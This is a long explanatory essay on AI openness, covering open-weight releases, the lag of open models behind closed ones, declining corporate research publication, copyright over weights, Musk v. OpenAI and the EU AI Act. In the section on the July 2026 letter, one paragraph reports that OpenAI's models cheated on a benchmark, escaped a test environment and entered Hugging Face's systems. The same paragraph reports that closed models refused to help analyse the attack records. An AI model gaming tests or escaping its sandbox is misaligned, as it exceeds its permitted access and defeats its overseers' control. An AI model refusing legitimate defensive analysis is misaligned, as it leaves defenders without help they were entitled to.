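| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone | Apache 2.0 |
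| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody outside Meta | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone | Meta's own licence, with commercial limits |

In October 2026 Meta was offering its smallest models on the least restrictive terms. Glimmer had a standard open-source licence. Muse Spark Open was released under the "Muse Model License", whose "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use it for free, which implies that others could not.

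Wang said that Meta does not generally open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta tested Muse Spark Open against its own safety thresholds before releasing it, so safety was probably not just a pretext. But Meta had also begun to sell access to its models, which Zuckerberg had said in 2024 was not its business model.

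Model sales are still unlikely to matter much to Meta. PPC Land, a trade site for advertisers, points out that the August essay never mentions advertising in its more than 6,500 words, though advertising brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. If Meta kept Muse Wonder closed to protect anything, it was more likely a lead over rivals or a business it hopes to have one day. AT&T likewise began to protect Unix before the company could freely sell it.

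Meta kept its August promise to publish a particular model, but did so late. Naming the model made the promise easy to check, but it also meant that the promise committed Meta to nothing further once the model was out. The company has made no comparable promise about Muse Wonder.

### Do costs force Chinese companies to close their models?

Chinese companies took the lead in open weights from Meta. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of the most important open-weight releases. It lists five by Meta and the French company Mistral from 2023 and early 2024, before the first Chinese release, DeepSeek V2, in May 2024. Every entry for 2025 is Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss, and every entry for 2026, up to August, is Chinese.

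In the spring of 2026 some of these companies seemed to be moving away from releasing weights. Alibaba had published many of its Qwen models, and other developers had made more than 113,000 versions of them, according to Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI*. It then launched three closed models for images, coding, and mixed text and sound. Z.ai, which had released the weights of GLM-5 in February, announced a closed version called GLM-5-Turbo. Alibaba said it had not given up on open source and would release more models, including smaller open ones.

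ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the change to money. Chinese developers had published weights to win attention while their models were worse than American ones, and after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 the others tried to match it. But the goodwill they earned did not give them the money to buy chips. ChinaTalk estimates that investors from the Gulf states had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI and about $100 million into the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The Chinese government praised open source in its plans but gave it little funding. Small open models might help a company find customers abroad, but they would not pay for the huge data centres that the best models need.

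The closures were a smaller change than they seemed. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's largest model of September 2025, Qwen3-Max, as available only through the company's service, and ChinaTalk notes that Tencent and Baidu also kept their main models closed. In November 2026, according to Bloomberg, Alibaba again withheld the weights when it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max.

Z.ai went back to publishing weights, releasing those of GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K2.6 in April and Kimi K3 in July. In October it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without material on cyberattacks to make it less useful to hackers, and it published the weights about two weeks later, on 4 November. ChinaTalk was therefore right about Alibaba but generalized too far from a few weeks of announcements.

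Alibaba closed its best models while Moonshot published its own, the opposite of what the simplest theory of complements would predict. Alibaba rents out cloud computing, which people need more of when models are free, whereas Moonshot mainly has its models to sell. One explanation is that customers can run an open Qwen model on anyone's computers, so Alibaba gets only part of the extra business. Moonshot may also gain more from being noticed. ChinaTalk concedes that it is easier to create excitement with an open model than with a closed one that nobody wants to pay for.

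The Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that openness advanced in 2026, pointing to falling costs, a narrowing performance gap and rapidly growing use. It cites Mozilla's finding that use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90 percent in June 2026. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence.

The OSI mostly describes what users choose, whereas ChinaTalk describes what developers can afford. The OSI's own figures show that open models handle 20 percent of the text that people process with AI but bring in only 4 percent of the revenue, which supports ChinaTalk's account. Closed models earn the other 96 percent on 80 percent of the text, or six times as much for the same amount. The developer of an open model may not even receive the revenue it generates, because any company can host the model and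 charge for it.

Mozilla also reports that in August DeepSeek became the first open-weight developer to raise its list price, making output 2.3 to 4.6 times as expensive. That month open models took eight of the top ten places by volume on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. OpenRouter's figures overstate how popular open models are because they leave out people who use a developer's own service directly, as most customers of the closed companies do.

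### xAI and Mistral

When Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, one of his complaints was that it had abandoned openness. Two weeks later he promised that his own company, xAI, would open its main model, and it published the weights of Grok-1 within days. In February 2025 he said xAI would open each version once the next one was mature, and that he expected to open Grok 2 within a few months. The weights came out in August, as Grok 2.5, under a licence that forbids using the model to train others. Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months.

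That would have been February 2026. Epoch AI's list from the end of May still marks Grok 4 and a small version of Grok 3 as closed. Lambert's timeline omits even the Grok models that xAI did release, so it doesn't show whether Musk kept his word about Grok 3. His rule resembles HashiCorp's Business Source License because under both, the company gives away a product after most of its sales are over.

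Mistral started in 2023 by releasing small models under the Apache licence. In February 2024 it launched its first large model, Mistral Large, as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft. It then published the weights of some models under its own licences. IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, explains that one of these, the non-production licence, bars anyone, whatever their size or revenue, from supplying the model commercially without a separate agreement. That is much stricter than Llama's licence, which affects only a few very large companies.

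In January 2025 Mistral renewed its commitment to the Apache licence for its general-purpose models, but in May it launched a closed model, Mistral Medium 3. In December it released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache licence. Kitson reports that by October 2026 it had also released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model meant to challenge Chinese companies' dominance in open weights. The January 2025 commitment was a better guide to how Mistral would eventually release its largest models than to what it would do in the next few months.

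### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company gives up less by releasing the weights of a model that is already behind the best closed models, and users lose less by choosing that model if the gap is small. People usually measure the gap by how long ago the best closed model was as good as the best open one is now.

Epoch AI does this for every day in a period and averages the results. It counts an open model as having caught up if its score is not significantly worse than the closed model's, since every score is uncertain. From January to late May 2026 the average lag was four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. If Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

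Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months by fitting trends to data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla calculates that this task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lead means the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. If both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year, but Mozilla describes its method as simplified and expects the gap to reset with every round of releases.

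The most recent figures are from 3 December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index designed to track them over time, and found when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Amazon had published Ergo's weights two days before the comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

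| Source | What it measured | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many tests combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Another combined index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lag depends heavily on the day it is measured, because it grows until someone releases a better open model and then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at its release in July, so if no better open model had followed, the lag would have passed six months by early November. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. An average like Epoch AI's is a better guide to the usual lag than a figure for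 any single date.

These averages are probably too low. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. The closed companies also hold back some of their best models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* to measuring all models with one fixed set of tests, since each test reflects the period when it was designed. Nearly every new model may pass an old test, which makes the gap look small.

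The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking in October 2026, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Mozilla found that open models matched closed ones at designing web pages but were clearly behind in expert office work.

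### Who signed the July 2026 letter

By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models were popular enough in the United States that the government was debating whether to restrict them. Twenty-five companies and groups published a letter on 24 July, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging the government not to crack down on open weights. The first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

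Most of the companies on that list sell products or services that complement AI models. Nvidia makes chips that run models from any developer. Microsoft rents out computers, and IBM and Palantir sell software and services that can use a free model as easily as a paid one. Hugging Face distributes models, while Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would otherwise have to pay for them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* concludes that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights.

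Google and OpenAI fit this less well. Constantin named them and Anthropic as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown, but Google and OpenAI both signed the letter within days. They may have thought restrictions would hurt them too, since Google sells cloud computing and both publish some smaller models. Signing also required little of them, because the letter was a request to the government and they could support it while keeping their best models closed, as both did.

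Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. Anthropic would gain commercially if the government restricted its open competitors, and Nvidia would gain if it did not. These interests are a reason to examine both companies' arguments carefully, but they do not make either one wrong.

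An incident that month gave both sides evidence. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark and got into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial closed models refused, on security grounds, to help Hugging Face analyse the records of the attack, so it ran open models on its own computers instead. Nvidia, which launched an alliance to promote open models three days after the letter, argued that defenders need AI they can inspect and run themselves. This is a good reason to have capable open models, but it does not address Amodei's point. OpenAI could shut down or correct the models that had escaped, but no developer can do that once others have downloaded the weights.

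## How has the publication of AI research changed?

People who download a model's weights can run and adapt it, but to train a better one they also need to know how its developers made it. For most of the 2010s, developers published much of this information in their papers.

### Why would a company publish?

In a 1942 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described the academic norm of publishing. He argued that scientists build on each other's findings, so a discovery belongs to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". His example was Henry Cavendish, who left important results unpublished in the eighteenth century. Merton thought people could admire Cavendish's modesty, but that he had failed in a scientist's duty to share. University researchers have good reason to publish, because it gets them hired and promoted.

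Companies gain from publishing too, partly because it helps them recruit. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied job offers to biologists with doctorates. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best candidates tend to get both high pay and permission to publish, which would skew a comparison between people. Firms that let their scientists publish offered roughly a fifth less than firms that did not. Apple's secrecy had put off AI researchers, and in December 2016 its new head of AI research told a conference that his staff could now publish.

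Companies also publish to gain standing and to learn from outsiders. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1990 that doing basic research gives a firm access to a network of information. The firm's scientists can follow work elsewhere because they do similar work, and outsiders talk to them because the scientists have something to offer in return.

These benefits do not always justify the cost. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi matched scientific articles and patents to listed American companies from 1980 to 2006. They then used share prices and takeover prices to estimate how much investors valued research and patents. Articles per company fell by roughly a fifth per decade. Investors also came to value research less, while the value of patents held steady. Arora and his colleagues concluded that most of the decline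 in articles came from companies doing less science, and that greater secrecy was unlikely to be the main cause. AI companies, by contrast, have been doing more research while telling outsiders less about it.

### The open years

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which described the Transformer, a model design that processes all the words of a passage at once and calculates how relevant each is to the others. Google also released code for it. A year later OpenAI used the design in its first GPT model, and nearly every large language model since has built on it. Google patented the Transformer but has not used the patent to stop competitors.

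Publishing made company laboratories the equals of the best universities. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures quoted by Sifted. It ranked behind only Google and Meta in influence, ahead of Microsoft, Stanford and Berkeley.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 shows how much a company might then reveal about a model it was about to sell. The paper gave the number of weights (175 billion), the computing power used in training, and the share of training text from each of five sources. But OpenAI was already vague about two of the sources, which it called only "Books1" and "Books2".

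### OpenAI and Google stop explaining their models

In March 2023 OpenAI published a long technical report on GPT-4 that left out nearly all of this. Citing competition and safety, the company gave no details of the model's size or design, the hardware, the computing power, the data or the training method. It did report results, such as a score around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and showed that it had predicted one measure of GPT-4's performance from far smaller models. But its graph of that prediction gave computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could not work out how much GPT-4 had needed.

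Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason for the secrecy than safety at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He called the secrecy a sign that the field was maturing. That fits Osterloh and Rota's view that sharing breaks down once an industry has a dominant design, since by 2023 AI companies had the Transformer and many customers.

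Google was tightening its rules on publishing at about the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff in February that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. OpenAI had been keeping up with Google by reading its papers. In 2022, Google had disclosed that its PaLM language model had 540 billion weights, but it withheld the size and design of PaLM 2 in its May 2023 report on that model.

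Google merged its main AI group with DeepMind in April 2023. Two years later the Financial Times described the merged laboratory's publication rules, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI were embargoed for six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Three former employees said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use or papers that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now.

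A six-month delay is longer than the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which is usually about four months. By the time a paper appears, competitors may have found the idea themselves or moved on to something else. The reluctance to criticise Gemini is worse for science than the delay, because it distorts the published record. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, since they never see the papers DeepMind does not publish.

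Pressure from scientists can still sometimes get a company to release its code. In May 2024, DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, but did not release the code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and in November DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use. That month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a rival that Smith and colleagues describe as fully open, including its training data. DeepMind probably released the code because it wanted biologists to use and respect AlphaFold. It depends less on outside researchers' approval to sell Gemini.

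### Counting what companies release

The tightening seems to have continued into 2026. In January, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies withholding research they might once have shared, which it said was slowing the exchange of ideas.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, has the best counts of how many models are released with their code. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 came out without their training code and four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. Epoch AI chooses the notable models by hand and keeps adding to the list, so later counts may differ. Part of the change comes from who builds the models. Companies built 87 of the 2025 models and universities built one, and university researchers have always had more reason to release code.

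The report also counts the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Companies working alone wrote 17 of the papers from 2021, 19 from 2022 and only six from 2024. These figures understate companies' involvement because they leave out papers written with universities. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. Citations take years to build up, so the 2024 list may still change. Even so, the fall from 19 to six is large, and it happened while companies were building more of the notable models.

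### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure disclosure more directly. They score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the December 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Thirty cover the model itself, including its design and tests, and 36 cover how people use it and what rules apply.

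| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' own search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports written by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' reports for seven, the researchers' search for six |

The averages are a poor guide to the trend. Scores rose in 2024 largely because companies wrote reports for the index, each disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. They also added companies they had not scored before, including xAI, which got 14.

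Some findings are less sensitive to these changes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) compares six companies that appear in all three editions. Among them, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. A harder test alone would not reverse the order, though different questions might. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, but it stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, all of which it had reported in 2024.

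Companies reveal least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models. Copyright gives them a strong reason not to disclose that data. Anthropic settled one lawsuit over books for $1.5 billion, and a published list of sources could help other copyright owners sue.

Companies with open-weight models split into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, well below the overall average. IBM, AI21 Labs and the other high scorer, Writer, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation that ordinary users do not. The index also covers more than research publication, so a company can gain points for a clear privacy policy or for rewarding people who report faults, even if it explains nothing about how it trains a model.

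### Published results, secret methods

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

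As mathematics, this release largely follows Merton's norm. Anyone can read the proofs, check them and build on them, and OpenAI gets the credit. But AI researchers learned little about how to build such a model, except that it could be done and that the model made progress on about one problem in eleven. Unlike a proof, a benchmark score needs other evidence to support it, because a model may have seen the questions in training. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

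Publishing proofs raises OpenAI's standing and helps its competitors very little, so the number of papers it publishes would be a poor measure of how open its AI research is. Companies sometimes keep the results secret as well, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in December 2026 with weaknesses they had found in cryptography.

Knowing that something is possible can still help competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI launched o1, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said the model had learned to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek published a working method for a similar model.

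### Who still explains how

DeepSeek's paper on that model, R1, is unusually informative. It describes how the model attempted mathematics and programming problems many times, a program checked the answers, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than the average for the same problem. The paper also has a section on failed approaches, which can save other laboratories a lot of money. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, which helps explain why it does badly on the Transparency Index despite writing such useful papers.

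In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave reasons for openness that fit Stern's account. He said that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead in a fast-changing technology, that DeepSeek's value lay in its team, and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work.

A few organisations publish nearly everything, as Ai2 does for its Olmo models. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, and attributes this to careful selection of the training data. Matching on several benchmarks does not show that the two models are equally good, but outsiders can study exactly what Ai2 did with the data, which they cannot do for Grok.

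Mozilla praises the Swiss model Apertus for its openness. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built it with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. The developers left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, so they had less to fear from describing their data. Lambert notes that Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models.

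Researchers also take knowledge with them when they leave a company. All eight people who wrote the Transformer paper had left Google by 2023, most of them to found start-ups, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought one of them back. DeepMind has tried to slow such departures with noncompete clauses. *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (TechRepublic, 2025) reported that these kept some people out of the industry for up to a year after they left. DeepMind was still losing researchers to competitors in August 2026, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). California, where most of DeepMind's American rivals are based, does not enforce noncompete clauses.

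Companies struggle to keep methods secret from other rich companies because staff change jobs. Universities and the public learn much less this way, because the new employer usually wants secrecy too. Similarly, when Symbolics hired MIT's programmers, their knowledge went to the company instead of into the shared software.

### Recht's proposal for open research

Ben Recht, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, wants researchers to build a competitive language model entirely in the open. *The World Is Something We Make* (Recht, 2026), a post of 26 October, argues that machine learning advanced quickly because researchers shared tasks, code and benchmarks, so anyone could rerun a competitor's work, improve it and publish the result. The statistician David Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility".

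Recht blames the end of this practice mainly on training data. He says companies did not want to admit what they had copied, then used competition and safety as excuses to close the rest of their research. Copyright explains the silence about data, but not why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it. Competition explains those omissions better, and Sutskever cited it as a reason.

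For Recht, an open model means open weights, code, data and process. He knows of only two projects committed to all of this, Ai2 and Marin, an open laboratory that posts its experiments online as it runs them. He considers both badly short of resources. Following his colleague Ion Stoica, he lists what a large AI project needs:

- *People*. Recht has met plenty who want to help.
- *Data*. Ai2, Marin and to some extent Nvidia have shown ways to build training sets without infringing copyright, although the data for the later stages of training remains a problem.
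- *Computing power*. This is the hardest to get, and Recht proposes that many organisations donate and share chips that would otherwise sit idle.

Sharing idle chips is technically difficult because the machines training a model must constantly exchange results, and connections between distant sites are slow. The start-up Prime Intellect managed it on a small scale in 2024, when it trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread over three continents. Meta's Muse Spark Open has about 80 times as many weights.

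Recht expects that if researchers had a fully open model as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, they would learn within months to train it 1,000 times more efficiently. He bases this on DAWNBench, a contest to train models quickly and cheaply. Its entrants worked on models small enough for many teams to train repeatedly, which few teams could afford to do with a large language model. His forecast is therefore very optimistic, but even a much smaller gain would let more universities afford further experiments.

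The volunteers would also have to agree on what the model is for. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, replied to Recht that supporters of open AI share a method but have different goals. He thinks the same thing happened to free software, which began as a campaign for users' freedom and ended up mostly serving developers. Recht, for example, wants research that does not depend on the large AI companies, while a business that only wants a cheaper model might stop donating its chips once it had one.

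## Can law keep AI models open, or close them?

A group that built a fully open model, as Recht proposes, might want to stop companies from making closed versions of it. Software developers can do this with the GPL, which relies on copyright. Nobody knows whether copyright covers a model's weights, so a similar licence for models may not be enforceable.

### Does copyright cover weights?

American copyright protects only works with a human author. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that most model weights probably fail this test. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office reasons similarly about AI-generated text and pictures. It compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the machine determines how they are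 carried out. Weights are also functional, and copyright does not protect procedures or methods of operation. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget, in *A legal minefield*, that a file of weights is "basically data".

*Apple v. Franklin* supports the view that copyright can protect model weights, since it held that copyright protects binaries even though people cannot read them. Someone who downloads a model copies the whole file, just as Franklin copied Apple's programs. Henderson and Lemley reply that a binary comes from source code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. A court could still decide that a developer's control over training makes the developer the author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that there is no settled precedent.

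European database law might protect model weights. A company based in the EU can own a right in a database if it invested heavily in collecting, checking or presenting the contents. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* argues that weights could qualify, which would make open licences easier to enforce. But European courts do not count money spent on creating the data, and training looks more like creating numbers than collecting them. The right would also protect only EU-based developers such as Mistral, so probably not Meta or DeepSeek.

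| | If copyright covers weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | Users need it and can rely on it | Users do not need it |
| Copyleft | The owner can sue anyone who closes a modified version | The owner can sue only people who agreed to the terms |
| Ban on harmful uses | The owner can sue anyone who breaks the licence | The owner can sue only people who agreed to the terms |

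A developer can still put its conditions in a contract, but a contract binds only the people who accept it. Suppose a company releases a model on condition that users share their improvements, and one user accepts the terms and then posts a copy elsewhere. Anyone who takes that copy hasn't agreed to the terms, and without copyright the company has little basis for suing them. American courts are also sceptical of terms that people never had to accept and could find only by following a link.

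Bans on harmful uses are weak for the same reason. Henderson and Lemley found that companies had suspended some accounts, but no developer had sued a user who broke its terms. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama for military purposes, which Meta's terms forbid. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the weights back.

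Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found an acceptable-use policy in the documentation of only 106. Some developers also have policies that conflict with their own licenses. Alibaba has an acceptable-use policy for Qwen, but it releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which grants rights too broad to be compatible with the policy.

Henderson and Lemley see advantages in this weakness, because companies also write terms that forbid research and competition. Both scholars would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to ban.

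### What a company can take back

Uncertainty about whether copyright covers model weights threatens permissive releases less than copyleft ones. If copyright does not cover weights, users never needed the company's permission, so the company has nothing to revoke. If copyright does cover them, people who received a model under Apache 2.0 have an irrevocable licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which doesn't mention revocation. An owner might argue that it can withdraw permission it gave for free, but a business that had relied on the model would have a good defence. Custom licences give owners more power. Meta, for example, can end the licence of a Llama user who breaks its terms.

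None of this obliges a company to release its next model or to keep the same terms, as *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out. Copyleft would not either, even if copyright covered weights, because a company that trains a model by itself has no outside contributors who would have to agree to closing the next version.

A company could bind itself to openness by signing a contract with people who would enforce it. It could also write openness into the purposes of a charity, which is roughly what OpenAI's founders did.

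### OpenAI's promises and *Musk v. OpenAI*

OpenAI's December 2015 certificate of incorporation says the company "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This commitment carries more legal weight than the blog post that announced the company, because a charity has to pursue its stated purposes. But the phrases "seek to" and "when applicable" leave almost every decision to the directors.

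In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised even less. It wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It could therefore hold back GPT-2 the next year without breaking the charter.

In his first lawsuit, in February 2024, Elon Musk claimed that the certificate and the founders' emails amounted to an agreement to keep the technology open. He dropped that suit in June and filed a broader one in federal court in August. By the trial in spring 2026, the case was mainly about money. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit.

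On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because Musk had missed a three-year deadline. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

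The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Nor did it rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to dismiss the case as late because, on Musk's account of events, his claims fell within the three-year deadline, the Daily Journal reported. After issuing her decision, she said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

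The case is therefore little guide to whether a court would enforce a promise of openness, but it illustrates a practical problem. Companies that become less open usually do so over several years. Anyone who sues at the first sign of this may have little evidence of a broken promise, but may miss the deadline to sue by waiting for more.

Most people who would benefit from an open model could not have sued OpenAI, because state attorneys general are mainly responsible for holding charities to their purposes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and allowed it on conditions that mostly concerned safety and the non-profit's control of the company.

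### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act encourages developers to be open but does not require it. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documents for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. The Act exempts open-source models from both duties. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people use, change and distribute it, and inno3 explains that the developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. Developers do not have to publish their training data, so a model can qualify without meeting the OSI's definition.

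Even under the exemption, developers of open models must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training content, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or restrict companies with many users. Llama's special rule for very large companies therefore seems to disqualify it.

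The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations used is six times the number of weights, multiplied by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads in training. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold.

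A small developer saves some paperwork by publishing its weights, but the developer of a very large model saves much less. A company is unlikely to give up substantial sales for either saving.

### How the United States tried to control cryptography

Governments can also use the law to prevent publication. The United States tried to do this with cryptography from the 1970s to 2000.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Until then the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had dominated cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the engineers' society IEEE that publishing papers on the subject might violate arms-export law. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented two of his students' papers at a conference himself,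 because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

In 1981 a group of academics and officials proposed a compromise in which authors would voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the authors could refuse. The arrangement depended on everyone's cooperation. In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

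The government had more power over software. It classed encryption programs as munitions, so exporting one generally required a licence. In practice, companies could export programs with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days by trying keys on about 120 computers. The American version used 128-bit keys, and trying them all would have taken 2^88 times as long.

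Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Other people put it on the Internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source of a newer version and rebuilt the program legally.

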